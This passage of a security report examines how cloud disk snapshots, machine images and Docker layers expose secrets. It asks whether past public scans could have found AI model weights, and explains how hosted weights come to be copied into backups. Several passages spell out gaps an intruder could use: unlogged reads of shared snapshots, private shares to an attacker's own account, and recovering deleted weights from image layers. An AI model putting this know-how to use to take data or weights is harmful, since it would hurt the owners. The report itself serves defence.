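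| Where it applies | One account in one Region, unless set by a company-wide policy | The same |

A snapshot hidden by the block is still set to "public", so strangers can use it again if the owner later turns the block off or switches to the weaker mode, according to AWS's *Block public access for Amazon EBS snapshots*. AWS's reference page for the function, *EnableSnapshotBlockPublicAccess*, gives the same warning.

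A company might, for example, have a public snapshot from 2019 that nobody remembers. An administrator turns on "block all sharing" in 2024, and strangers can no longer list the snapshot. In 2026 a colleague turns the block off to publish some test data, and the 2019 snapshot becomes public again. To avoid this, the owner should not only turn on the block but also find any public snapshots and make each one private. Classmethod's guide includes a way to list them across all Regions.

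Blocking public snapshots doesn't stop anyone from publishing an image of the same disk. AWS warns that people with access to a public image can create volumes from the snapshots behind it, so an owner needs to block both public snapshots and public images in every Region she could use. An account with 28 Regions enabled, as McCarthy's had in June 2024, would have 56 settings to check.

### One policy for a whole company

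Large companies often have hundreds of AWS accounts, which they can manage together through AWS Organizations. *Amazon Web Services announces declarative policies* (1 December 2024) introduced a way to impose settings on all of them at once. An administrator writes a policy that turns on the blocks and attaches it to the whole organisation or to a group of accounts. Accounts that join later inherit the policy, according to AWS's *Simplify governance with declarative policies*.

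The people who run an individual account can't change a setting that the policy controls. In the example of the 2019 snapshot, the colleague with the test data would have had to ask for a policy change. The restriction also hampers an intruder who has taken over one account and wants to make a snapshot public.

The administrator can write the error message that staff see when the policy stops them. Mitiga thought some developers made database snapshots public because it was easier than dealing with AWS's access rules. For disk snapshots, the message could link to instructions for sharing with a named account, which might make public sharing less tempting.

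AWS's *Declarative policy syntax and examples* lists an option to block all public sharing of snapshots, but the strongest option for images blocks only new sharing. A company can therefore hide its public disk snapshots with a single policy, but it has to find images that are already public one by one.

AWS's *EC2 policies* describes a status report that shows how each setting is configured across the company's accounts and Regions. To prepare, an administrator could use it to see where the block is off, but she would need a separate search to find which snapshots and images are public.

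The policy also covers only accounts that belong to the organisation, so it misses the "shadow IT" accounts that worried Bishop Fox. Forgotten copies are probably most likely to survive in those shadow accounts.

It is unknown how many companies use these policies. The nearest evidence comes from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of the monitoring company's customers. It found that 96% used AWS Organizations, but only 2.3% used organisation-wide permission rules called service control policies to limit access to trusted accounts and networks, and 0.4% used a newer kind called resource control policies. Those tools serve a different purpose from the snapshot block, which is a declarative policy and simpler to write, so its use could be much higher. The figures do suggest that companies can use AWS Organizations without using the controls that come with it.

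### Databases and other services

Amazon's manuals for database snapshots don't mention any such block. An owner can still make an unencrypted manual snapshot public in RDS or DocumentDB. AWS warns owners in both manuals not to include private information, and adds in the DocumentDB manual that every AWS account would have access to the data. The company-wide policies don't help either, because they include settings for disk snapshots and machine images but none for databases.

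Encrypting the database prevents public sharing. A company could also use a service control policy to forbid staff from changing who can use a database snapshot, but this might stop them from sharing with named accounts too.

Otherwise, owners have to look for exposures after they happen. They can list their public RDS snapshots with an AWS command that works only on Unix-like systems and covers one Region at a time. They can also turn on an automated check, described in AWS's *rds-snapshots-public-prohibited*, that flags any public RDS snapshot. The results can take up to 12 hours to appear, and the check isn't available in some Regions, including Cape Town and Melbourne. The dating app's database that Mitiga found was public for less than four hours, so the check might not have flagged it until the exposure had ended.

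The same problem exists outside databases. AWS customers can store scripts for managing their servers as "Command documents" and make them public. McCarthy's *Publicly Exposed AWS SSM Command Documents* (ramimac.me, 2024) reports 2,472 public documents and 982 accounts that shared at least one. AWS had a setting to block public sharing of these documents, but it was off by default.

McCarthy ran a secret-finding program over the scripts and found a working AWS key and a working token for the messaging service Slack in one of them. He had no good way to reach the owner, so he put the key on GitHub, knowing that AWS watches for leaked keys there and restricts them. The key stopped working within 24 hours of AWS's restriction. The document it came from was still public when he published his post.

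Only one working Amazon key turned up in 3,743 scripts, a much better result than the scans of machine images produced. McCarthy still argued that AWS should turn the block on by default, as it had done elsewhere. The argument applies equally to disk snapshots, since most customers never need to publish one and those who do could turn the block off.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Tita scanned machine images on Azure, and Agavriloae and Josephs scanned them on Google Cloud. Many of the images came from marketplaces or established publishers. These scans don't show how well either cloud protects an ordinary customer's disk snapshots, which follow separate rules.

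Azure appears to have no setting that opens a disk snapshot to every Azure customer. An owner can give particular users permission to read the snapshot, or create a temporary download link. Anyone who has the link can normally use it until it expires, so posting it on a public web page would expose the snapshot. But strangers can't browse a list of these links as they can with AWS's public snapshots.

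Google Cloud's instructions for sharing with all signed-in users cover custom images, and it is less clear whether an owner can share an ordinary disk snapshot this way. If so, a stranger would probably still need to know the name of the owner's project, as with images. A company can also restrict sharing to organisations it approves, which serves much the same purpose as AWS's blocks.

On both clouds, the main protection therefore seems to be that exposed disks are hard to find. This makes mass searches like Morris's difficult, but it also makes outside researchers less likely to find and report a mistake.

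### Can an owner tell whether someone read a public snapshot?

When Bishop Fox released Dufflebag, it wrote that there was "no good way to know" whether anyone had read data from a public snapshot. AWS's current manual suggests that claim is now too strong.

AWS records activity in each account in a log called CloudTrail. According to AWS, the owner's log shows one type of event when someone copies a shared snapshot and another when someone creates a volume from it. These are the two steps a stranger normally takes.

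According to the manual, these events cover snapshots "you have shared with others", and the same page describes making a snapshot public as one way of sharing it. Public snapshots are therefore probably covered, but AWS never says so. A company could easily check by publishing an empty snapshot, copying it from a second account and looking at the first account's log. AWS also doesn't say in the manual when it introduced the events, so Bishop Fox may have been right at the time.

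Even if the events do cover public snapshots, an empty log wouldn't prove that nobody had read one, because CloudTrail's history goes back only 90 days by default. An owner who discovers that a snapshot has been public for three years can check only about 8% of that time, unless she had already arranged to keep the log for longer.

AWS also has a set of functions that read a snapshot directly, one block at a time, without copying it or creating a volume. In July 2021, AWS (2021) announced that customers could log these reads when users in their own account made them. This logging is off by default and costs extra. It doesn't help with outsiders, because AWS states that when someone acts on a snapshot another account has shared with them, the owner's account doesn't receive the record. Here too, AWS refers to shared snapshots without specifying public ones. If the functions work on public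 snapshots, a stranger could read the whole disk without leaving a record in the owner's log.

A recorded copy is therefore good evidence that someone took the data. Finding no recorded copy is fairly weak evidence that nobody did, so Bishop Fox's advice to assume that someone has read an exposed snapshot is still sensible.

For databases, it is unclear whether AWS has yet added the record of outsiders' copying that was missing when Mitiga tested RDS in 2022.

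The moment a disk snapshot becomes public is easier to detect. Frichette notes that CloudTrail records the change, so an owner can set up an alert for it. If the block is on, a failed attempt to make a snapshot public leaves an error in the log, according to Datadog's *Stealing an EBS snapshot by creating a snapshot and sharing it*. The attempt could be a developer's mistake or the first sign of an intruder.

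However, an owner has to choose the right alert. AWS also sends automatic notices about snapshots, including one for sharing. According to AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS*, that notice goes to the account receiving the snapshot, and making a snapshot public doesn't trigger it, so an owner can't rely on it to detect public snapshots.

She can also monitor the block itself. AWS's *ebs-snapshot-block-public-access* describes a check that flags any Region where the setting is weaker than "block all sharing", although the check isn't available in Thailand, Taipei, New Zealand or central Mexico. AWS also sends a notice when someone changes the setting, but *Monitor block public access for Amazon EBS snapshots using EventBridge* (2026) describes these notices as "best effort", so some may not arrive.

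### How many snapshots are public now?

There seems to be no published count from 2025 or 2026 of public disk snapshots or of accounts that use the block. Duo's 2018 figure of 116,386 may still be the latest exact count of public snapshots.

Frichette's undated guide gives a count of "tens of thousands". It links to Morris's talk, so it can't be older than August 2019. It refers to version 3.0 of Prowler, a security-checking tool, which came out around the end of 2022, so someone must have edited at least that part later. The guide doesn't mention the block on public snapshots, which suggests most of the text predates November 2023. The count could come from any point in those four years, so it shouldn't be used as a current figure.

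Aryon's 2026 estimate of brief exposures is recent, but it has no separate figure for snapshots.

Anyone with an AWS account could count public snapshots again from the lists in each Region, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the number had fallen since 2018, owners might have deleted their snapshots or made them private, or they might only have hidden them behind a block that a colleague could later remove. Outsiders can't tell which happened because they can't see hidden snapshots or another account's settings. AWS could publish figures on hidden snapshots and account settings.

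### Sharing with the wrong account

The blocks apply only to public sharing. An owner can still share a snapshot with a named account, and the blocks don't check whether she typed the right 12-digit account number or whether a contractor she gave access to in 2022 still works for her.

Encryption gives some protection when an owner shares a snapshot with the wrong account, because she must also share the key. But if she enters the same wrong account number for both, the recipient can read the data. For a disk snapshot, AWS would automatically notify the recipient, who might learn of the error before she does.

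The owner can correct a mistaken share by removing the account number from the snapshot's list of permitted accounts. But if the recipient has already copied the snapshot, the copy belongs to the recipient's account and the owner can't delete it. The same is true of any copy a stranger made of a public snapshot before the owner blocked public sharing.

An intruder who controls an account can exploit this gap by sharing a snapshot with his own account, which neither block prevents. The snapshot never appears on the public list, so none of the researchers' scans would have found it.

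## Could these scans have found AI model weights?

These scans almost certainly could not have found AI model weights. The researchers were looking for passwords and keys, which are short pieces of text, and most of them skipped big disks or big files to save time and money. A large AI model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. None of the scans found a secret model, but the results would probably look the same if some of the snapshots had held one.

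AI companies have exposed model files, or the keys to them, in other ways. In the best-known case, a download link shared by Microsoft's AI researchers gave access to 38 terabytes of private data, though nobody has shown that the data included secret weights.

### How big are a model's weights?

Developers call each number in a model's weights a parameter. The total size is easy to work out:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

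Developers often store each parameter in 2 bytes. Using 1 byte or half a byte makes the model smaller but usually reduces its quality somewhat.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB |
| 70 billion | 0.5 | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB |

Developers usually split large models into numbered files of several gigabytes each, so that if a download fails, only one file has to be downloaded again instead of the whole model. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, comes in 30 such files, most of them just under 5 GB. A few much smaller files describe the model's structure and vocabulary.

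A search program can miss weights because it never opens the disk they are on, or because it opens the disk but skips the weight files.

### What the image scans skipped

| Search | Disks skipped | Files kept |
|---|---|---|
| Security Café, AWS | Images with more than three disks, or any disk over 200 GB | Certain names, up to about 25 MB |
| Tita, Azure | Under 1.8 GB or over 260 GB | Similar names, same size limit |
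| Agavriloae and Josephs, Google Cloud | No size limit reported | 150 name endings linked to secrets |
| Bishop Fox, Dufflebag tool | No size limit mentioned | Sensitive names, or text that looks like a secret |

On AWS, the disk limits removed 1,080 images, about 4% of those remaining at that stage. Some of the removed images had 28 disks, and one had a 20 TB disk. Scanning them would have been slow and expensive, but if any small publisher had left a very large model in a public image, it was probably in this group. A trillion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per parameter couldn't have been in any image that the researchers kept, because three 200 GB disks hold only 600 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter would have fitted on one disk.

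The program would still have ignored it. A 25 MB file holds only 12.5 million parameters at 2 bytes each, and the owner would have had to split the 140 GB model into 5,600 pieces to get under the limit. The pieces would also have needed names like those of settings files or login keys.

Security Café's program applied the size limit to each item that matched a name on the list, but when the item was a folder, it copied everything inside, regardless of size. Some Git folders held more than 8 GB, which crashed the server until the researchers gave it a 50 GB disk. People often download AI models with Git, and a common add-on for large files keeps a second copy of the weights inside the Git folder. The researchers could therefore have copied a few smaller models without knowing it, because the program they then ran on the folders looks for secrets and wouldn't have reported a model. Most models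 that people download this way are public anyway.

The AWS scan collected 500 GB in total, about the size of three and a half copies of a 140 GB model. Tita collected 120 GB from 15,000 Azure images, an average of 8 MB per image.

Agavriloae and Josephs don't print their full list of 150 file name endings for Google Cloud, so it might include one that developers also use for weights. But they passed the files to a program that searches for secrets, and the images were unlikely places for private models. About 31% of the 148 million files they counted ended in ".file" or ".dirtree". Fedora CoreOS, a free version of Linux, uses these endings for its own system files, which fits the earlier suspicion that the scan mostly covered operating systems from established publishers.

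### Dufflebag and the database searches

Dufflebag would almost never flag model weights, because it searches for text that resembles a password or key, and weights aren't text. The tool may well read large files, since Bishop Fox's instructions for it mention no size limit. But if the bytes of a 140 GB model were random, the chance that "password" would appear anywhere in them would be about 1 in 130 million.

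A company can make the tool search for its own name, and a user could also make it search for weight files, which often have distinctive extensions such as ".safetensors" or ".ckpt". Either a thief or a company looking for its own models could make that change.

Morris's 2019 search also came too early to reveal much about today's models. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the best-known language model of that year, had 1.5 billion parameters and would take up 3 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Few companies then had a language model that took up hundreds of gigabytes.

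Mitiga and McCarthy searched databases, where hardly anyone would store model weights. McCarthy did open Cinemark's 3.5-terabyte snapshot, so a researcher can examine a copy much larger than most models. The limits in the image scans were meant to control costs across thousands of disks.

### Docker images

GitGuardian, a company that makes secret-finding software, came across model files when it searched Docker Hub in the last quarter of 2024, but left them out. Docker Hub is a public site where developers share packaged software, called Docker images. A Docker image contains a program and the files it needs, which can include an AI model, whereas a machine image on AWS contains a whole server's disk.

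Each Docker image consists of layers, and each layer holds the files that one step of the build added. GitGuardian's researchers found more than 9 million collections of images and then had to reduce an impossible amount of data. The figures below combine GitGuardian's account with the slides from its researcher, Valadon, in *Fresh Secrets From The Docks*:

| What the researchers kept | Amount left | Data left |
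|---|---|---|
| Every image they had listed | 26 million images | 11 PB |
| At most five versions from each collection | 15 million images | 6.5 PB |
| One copy of each duplicated layer | 44 million layers | 4.8 PB |
| Layers from the two build steps that copy in outside files | 18 million layers | 412 TB |
| Layers of up to 45 MB | 16 million layers | 50 TB |

The last cut removed only about a tenth of the layers but 88% of the data. GitGuardian writes that some layers "store Machine Learning models" and reach 150 GB, and that such large layers don't necessarily contain interesting secrets. Skipping them was sensible for a search that went on to find 100,000 working secrets. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* also lists oversized model layers among those the researchers skipped, though it puts the scanned total at 30 TB.

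Valadon's slides also show that 99% of the layers made by copying in files were smaller than 200 MB. The other 1%, roughly 180,000 layers, would include any large model that a developer had copied into an image as a single layer. A developer can also have the build download a model from the internet, but GitGuardian had already excluded layers from that kind of step, so it would have missed those models whatever their size.

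Deleting a file in a later step doesn't remove it from the layer that added it. Valadon demonstrates this with a settings file. Likewise, if a developer copied private weights into an image for a test, deleted them in a later step and published the image, strangers could still extract the weights.

The 150 GB layers don't show that anyone leaked anything. Docker Hub exists for sharing software, and many of the models in its public images are probably ones anyone may download. Somebody would have to open the layers and compare the files with published models to find out whether they are.

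### What the scans' silence is worth

Suppose a search had a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a secret model if one was there. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds that one was there by 0.95, barely changing them. The chance was probably below 5% for the image scans, because the researchers were checking for something else and would have had to find the model by accident. The lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence that public images are free of secret weights, though it doesn't suggest that they contain any.

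The searches could more easily have found credentials that gave access to weights than the weights themselves. Each root key that Security Café found would have given access to any models stored in its account, but the researchers didn't explore the accounts, so they wouldn't have known if one held valuable models.

### The file lists from AWS

The same researchers saved lists of file names, which could help because they give each file's full path. The researchers left analyzing these lists for future work, but nobody seems to have published a search of them for model weights.

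Such a search would take little effort, because it needs only the text of the lists. Numbered files with an extension typical of model weights would be easy to spot, and the folder would often carry the model's name. If that name belonged to a well-known public model, the discovery would be harmless.

An unfamiliar name would be harder to interpret. The researchers describe the lists as containing paths, so a searcher might not learn how large a file was or whether it held a real model. To find out, she would have to reopen the image, if it was still public, and compare its files with published ones. The lists also leave out the 1,080 images with the biggest disks or the most disks, and they come from a December 2023 catalogue, which predates many of today's large models. Finding no weights in the lists would be decent evidence about small publishers' images at that time, but weak evidence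 about anything later.

### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

In June 2023, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, were scanning the internet for exposed storage when they found a Microsoft GitHub page with an Azure link for downloading image-recognition models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the whole storage account, which also held 38 TB of private data.

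Azure lets a customer share stored files through a link with a built-in token. The customer chooses which files the link opens, what visitors can do with them and when access ends. This link gave visitors full control of everything in the account, when it should have only let them read the public models. A stranger could have copied, changed or deleted any of the files.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
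| 20 July 2020 | The link appears on GitHub, with access due to end on 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | Someone extends access to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft cancels the token |
| 18 September 2023 | Wiz publishes the case |

The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. Microsoft (2023) says that both workstation owners had since left the company and that the link exposed no customer data.

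Somebody renewed the link the day after it expired, so its owner hadn't forgotten it at that point. The mistake was that the link gave access to too much. The backups are closer to a forgotten copy, since their owners had left the company, but it's unclear from either report whether anyone at Microsoft still knew about them. Wiz also doesn't say when the backups were added to the storage account or whether the 2020 version of the link was equally broad, so the private data may have been exposed for less than three years.

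The storage would still have looked private to an administrator checking the account's settings, and Azure kept no record of the token because the employee's browser had created it. Microsoft's program for finding such links in its public code flagged this one, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the alert as a false alarm.

The case shows little about weights, despite its connection with AI. Microsoft was giving away the models Wiz describes, and neither company reports any unpublished model in the account or gives a full inventory. Microsoft describes the exposed information as unique to the two former employees and their workstations, yet 38 TB is a lot for two workstations and could hold about 270 copies of a 140 GB model. AI researchers could well have had unpublished weights on their machines, but that is only a guess.

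Wiz was more concerned that a stranger could have tampered with the public models. The models were in a file format that can carry code, which runs when someone loads the model. An attacker could have replaced them with infected versions and reached everyone who downloaded models from Microsoft's page. Wiz doesn't report that anybody did this.

This was a storage account, which Azure did not list publicly. The workstation backups still resembled disk snapshots, because each contained private material unrelated to the models Microsoft meant to share. The case also shows that an owner can overlook even a very large copy.

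### Keys to private models

Wiz later found a clearer route to private weights. For its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It looked beyond the companies' main pages, at old versions of code, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts.

They found working secrets from 65% of the companies. They had left out the few without a GitHub presence, so this probably means about 30 companies.

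At one company, which Wiz doesn't name, a deleted copy of a project contained a token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. The same company's employees had also leaked keys that exposed the training data of many private models.

This is much stronger evidence about weights than the Microsoft case, because the company had chosen to keep these models private. Wiz doesn't say how large or valuable they were, and the thousand models could include many small experiments and slightly altered versions of public ones. Wiz also doesn't say whether anyone had used the token before its researchers found it.

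A token is also the kind of short text that the snapshot researchers collected. If a developer had saved this one in a settings file on a server, a public copy of the disk could have exposed all 1,000 models without containing any of them. A scan with a 25 MB file limit could have found the token. But Security Café had tested only about half of its categories of possible secrets when it published, so it may have collected such tokens without learning what they gave access to.

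Almost half of Wiz's warnings didn't reach the company or got no reply. Security Café and McCarthy had the same trouble with owners of exposed copies, and AI companies seem no easier to contact.

### Cases from 2026

Several AI services had security exposures in 2026, but these usually didn't include model weights. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which AI systems accept requests. Only 2% required a login. An open endpoint may let a stranger use a model at the owner's expense, but that is different from having a copy of it.

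In October, a storage bucket belonging to the AI company 302.ai exposed 22.7 TB of data in 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. They averaged about 1.3 MB, so most must have been far smaller than a typical weight file.

The case that did involve weights was a break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for its customers. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes what happened. On 6 October, Fireworks noticed that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and at first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders used a security incident at one of its outside cloud providers to get into a Fireworks development machine. By 10 November, the company had confirmed that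 intruders had reached some customers' secrets and datasets, along with incomplete model weights.

The Fireworks case shows that a company hosting other people's models can lose part of them to intruders, and that its first account of what they reached may change. Because the intruders broke in, the case doesn't show that Fireworks had forgotten a copy or made one public.

林 doesn't explain what "incomplete" means. If the intruders got 20 of a model's 30 files, they would be missing about a third of its parameters and couldn't run it as is. But many customers of hosting companies use modified versions of public models. A thief could fill the gaps in one of those with parameters from the public original, which might produce a working model somewhere between the original and the customer's version.

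## How could a hosted model's weights end up in a snapshot?

The simplest way is for someone, or an automatic schedule, to take a snapshot of a server's attached volume while the weights are on it. Many hosting setups avoid this by loading the weights onto drives built into the server or straight into memory, which ordinary snapshots don't include. But Amazon and Google publish instructions for putting a model or its software on a disk, copying the disk and starting new servers from the copy. Scheduled backups can then make many copies of the weights cheaply. In the example below, storing 60 restorable copies of a 1 TB model costs about $100 a month.

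### From the main store to the GPU

A model's weights have to be in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most of an AI system's calculations, before the model can answer anything. The main copy of the weights is usually in object storage, such as Amazon's S3 or Azure's Blob Storage. Much of the published guidance on moving weights from there is for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers and can add servers when demand rises. Amazon, Google and Microsoft call their versions EKS, GKE and AKS.

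AWS's *Preloading models to high-speed local storage to accelerate LLM startup* describes how Amazon's support staff helped a large customer whose models loaded slowly. Such models often exceed 900 GB. The customer's team put the model on a shared file system, which many servers can read at once. Whenever a new server started, a small program copied the model to that server's local drives in 32 parallel transfers, and the serving software then read it into GPU memory. According to AWS's *Efficient image and model caching strategies for AI/ML and generative AI workloads*, customers can link this type of file system to S3, which then copies each file from S3 the first time it is requested.

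A setup like this with ten servers and S3 behind it would have twelve copies of the weights: one in S3, one in the shared file system and one on each server's local drive. A snapshot of a server's attached volume would contain none of them, because S3 and the file system are separate services and snapshots don't cover local drives.

A local drive is physically part of the machine that hosts the virtual server. According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, Amazon erases these drives when the customer stops the server, and leaves their contents out of disk-backed machine images. The older, packaged kind of image includes those contents, but few public images are still of that kind. Google Cloud doesn't allow snapshots or images of local drives. One of its eight-GPU servers comes with 6,000 GiB of local storage, enough for six copies of a 1 TB model.

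Microsoft's *Best practices for ephemeral NVMe data disks in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* recommends local drives for storing models close to the GPUs. An Azure server can also keep its operating system on local storage. In that case, according to Microsoft's *Ephemeral OS disks for Azure VMs*, the owner can't take a snapshot of the disk or capture an image of the server.

### When "local disk" means an attached volume

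Instructions for serving a model often say to download it to "local disk", which may be a built-in drive or an attached volume, depending on the server. AWS's *Application Scaling and Performance* advises administrators to consider moving their servers' working storage to built-in drives for speed, which implies that it is otherwise on an attached volume. An administrator who skips that step could unintentionally put the weights on a disk that the company backs up every night. Deleting the files before the backup might not help, because a snapshot can also contain the remains of deleted files.

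Newer software can load the weights without writing them to the server's disk. *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage* (Deshmukh and Sethuraman, 2026) compares two ways of loading Microsoft's Phi-4, a model of about 29 GB. Downloading it from a public website to disk took about 113 seconds, and reading it from disk into the GPU took another 74. Streaming it from Blob Storage straight into GPU memory took about 10 seconds. The download time depends on the network, but streaming was about seven times faster than the read from disk alone.

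The weights still pass through a disk once in this setup, because a separate program has to download the model to temporary storage and upload it to Blob Storage before the first server can stream it. Deshmukh and Sethuraman warn that a model with 70 billion parameters or more may overflow the temporary storage unless the administrator enlarges it. The type of disk again determines whether a snapshot could capture this temporary copy.

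| Where the weights are | Would a snapshot of the server's attached volumes include them? |
|---|---|
| Object storage | No |
| Shared file system | No |
| Server's local drive | No |
| Attached volume | Yes |
| Container image | Only if a server has stored the image on an attached volume |
| Machine image | The image already contains its own copy |
| Main memory or GPU memory | No |

Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for building and running AI models, also attaches an EBS volume to the servers behind a real-time model, according to AWS's *Instance storage volumes*. However, Amazon manages these servers, and customers may not be able to take snapshots of their disks.

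### Tools that save memory

Some newer tools deliberately save what is in memory. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* describes a feature that pauses a running program and copies its state, including any model weights in GPU memory, to a Cloud Storage bucket. A new server can then resume the program from that point without loading the model from scratch.

The feature wouldn't work for a 1 TB model because it only supports programs that use one GPU or several L4s, a smaller type of GPU, and neither option has nearly enough memory. NVIDIA has an early prototype of a similar tool for single-GPU programs. Modal (2025), a company that runs other people's programs, freezes a program just before it takes its first request and keeps the frozen copy in Modal's own distributed file system.

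For smaller models, such tools can create a copy of the weights that doesn't look like model files, so someone searching a company's storage for typical weight-file names would probably miss it. Google's software does clean up obsolete copies, and owners can set rules for how long to keep them.

### Starting new servers from a copied disk

Companies often add servers because demand has suddenly risen, and an expensive GPU sits idle while a model loads. To shorten the delay, a company can prepare a disk with the model already on it and give each new server a copy.

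Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML* sets this out for model weights, using Google's open Gemma model as the example:

1. A program downloads the weights to a new disk.
2. The administrator takes a snapshot of the disk, which in these instructions creates a disk image.
3. Google's software uses the image to create a disk in each zone where the model will run. A zone is a subdivision of a Region.
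4. The servers in each zone read the weights from that zone's disk.

With two zones, this produces at least four copies: the original disk, the image and two serving disks. Google Cloud says this type of disk can load weights up to 11.9 times faster than downloading them from a model registry, so companies have a good reason to use it. They can also leave out the image. Google Cloud's *Automate data transfer from Cloud Storage to a Hyperdisk ML volume* describes a tool that fills each new disk directly from the main store.

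Google Cloud's *Use secondary boot disks to preload data or container images* describes a second method, in which an administrator puts a model on a blank disk and makes an image of it, and each new server gets its own disk created from that image. Google deletes each disk along with its server, but the image remains. Administrators can't update the disks on existing servers, so a changed model needs a new image and a new group of servers. Google recommends automating image creation. If administrators do, every release could add another image unless the automation also deletes the old ones.

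Amazon's equivalent instructions mostly concern container images, which are packaged software. In AWS's *Reduce container startup time on Amazon EKS with Bottlerocket data volume*, the administrator starts a server, downloads the container images, takes a snapshot of the volume that holds them and uses the snapshot for new servers. The script in AWS's *Preload container images into data volumes with EBS Snapshots* deletes the original server after taking the snapshot but keeps the snapshot.

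AWS also has a sample system that builds these snapshots automatically and points new servers to the latest one. The previous snapshot is then no longer in use but remains in the account until a person or program deletes it.

A snapshot like this contains weights only if someone put them in the container image, which the providers discourage for large models. AWS recommends putting weights in the image for smaller models that rarely change, and AWS's *Storage* advises customers to connect their servers to a storage service instead. Microsoft says to keep files over 30 GB out of the image. If companies follow this advice, a large model's weights are less likely to be in Amazon's preloading snapshots than in Google's disk images.

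Azure has a newer version of the same idea. Its Prepared Image Specification, in public preview since August 2026 according to *Release Notes* (2026), lets customers create server images with their container images already in place. Customers can also run scripts before or after capturing the image. A script run before the capture could presumably download a model, but the feature's stated purpose is to preload container images.

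People also put weights directly in Amazon machine images. In ainoya-dev's *Optimizing Model Load Times on EC2 with Pre-loaded AMIs*, an engineer who did this reports that the first read of each file was slow, because Amazon copies data from the underlying snapshot only when the server needs it. To address this, the engineer wrote a script that reads all the model files as soon as the server starts. Amazon has since made the approach more practical by adding a setting, announced in AWS's *Amazon EBS announces Provisioned Rate for Volume Initialization* (2025), that lets customers start hundreds of servers from an image and know how soon their disks will reach full speed.

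It is unclear how many companies preload weights in any of these ways. AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* reports that the slowest stage of starting a model varies with the model's size, so some companies would gain little from preloading. Streaming the weights is also a fast alternative and leaves no model on the server's disk.

### Copies that nobody chose to make

AWS doesn't back up a customer's volumes automatically, but its *What's the difference between an instance store and an EBS volume?* calls frequent snapshots a best practice and suggests a service that automates them. A company can set a rule once and leave it running for years. AWS also lets customers copy snapshots to other Regions or accounts and keep them for as long as auditors require.

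Suppose an administrator sets a rule in 2024 that backs up every volume in an account each night. In 2026 an engineer creates a volume in the same account to test a model. By the next morning there is a snapshot of the weights, even though the administrator has never heard of the model and the engineer may not know about the rule.

Now suppose that the model takes up 1 TB, the company keeps each daily snapshot for 30 days, and the rule also copies every snapshot to a second Region. Once the schedule has been running for a month, the number of snapshots is:

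30 days × 2 Regions = 60

Each snapshot can restore the whole model, even though Amazon saves only the data that has changed since the previous one. Counting the original volume, the company has 61 usable copies of the weights.

The bill is much smaller than that number suggests, because weights don't change while a model is in service. The first snapshot takes up 1,000 GB. If logs and other files change by 1 GB a day, each of the next 29 takes up only 1 GB:

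- One Region: 1,000 + 29 × 1 = 1,029 GB
- Two Regions: 2 × 1,029 = 2,058 GB

This assumes that Amazon also stores the copies in the second Region incrementally. For a price, CMS Open Data's *Disk image*, a tutorial from a particle-physics project, gives $0.05 per GB a month for storing disk images on Google Cloud. Amazon's snapshot prices may differ, but the same rate gives a reasonable idea of the scale:

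| What the company stores | Data | Monthly cost at $0.05 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| One leftover snapshot | 1,000 GB | $50 |
| 60 snapshots, with 1 GB changing each day | 2,058 GB | $103 |
| 60 snapshots, with a new model every week | About 10,000 GB | About $500 |
| 60 full copies | 60,000 GB | $3,000 |

If the server that runs the model costs $40 an hour, storing all 60 snapshots for a month costs about as much as running the server for two and a half hours. Even at twice the storage price, a company that runs several such servers around the clock could easily overlook the backups in its bill.

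Someone watching the bill could also easily miss snapshots accumulating, because each extra one adds only about five cents a month. The 60 snapshots together cost about $3 a month more than one in each Region would. Deleting all but the newest in each Region would save at most that $3 and leave two complete copies of the model.

Costs rise faster if the data changes. A company that replaces the whole model every week would have about five versions among its 30 snapshots in each Region. If a team restores the model to a new volume under a different encryption key, AWS makes the first snapshot of that volume a full copy, which adds another $50 a month in this example. Moving a snapshot to Amazon's archive also turns it into a full copy, at a different price.

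A retention rule limits how long these snapshots last. If the engineer deletes the test volume and the rule keeps working in both Regions, the last of the 60 snapshots should disappear within about a month. Copies that no such rule covers, such as a snapshot someone took by hand or an image made for an old release, are the most likely to survive for years. A single leftover snapshot of the model would cost $600 a year.

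All these figures depend on the weights being on an attached volume. If the same company kept the weights only on local drives, it could have the same backup rule and the same 60 snapshots, with no copy of the model in any snapshot.

### Who holds the account?

A developer that serves a model from its own cloud account can, in principle, find every copy there. Its staff can list the snapshots, change the backup rules and block public sharing. In other arrangements, someone else has that control.

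Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers to AWS customers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon has a "model deployment account" for each developer, which developers can't access. An answer to *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* on AWS re:Post, a help forum, quotes Amazon documentation that is worded differently. In that wording, each developer uploads its models to an "escrow account", and a separate Bedrock account has permission to use them.

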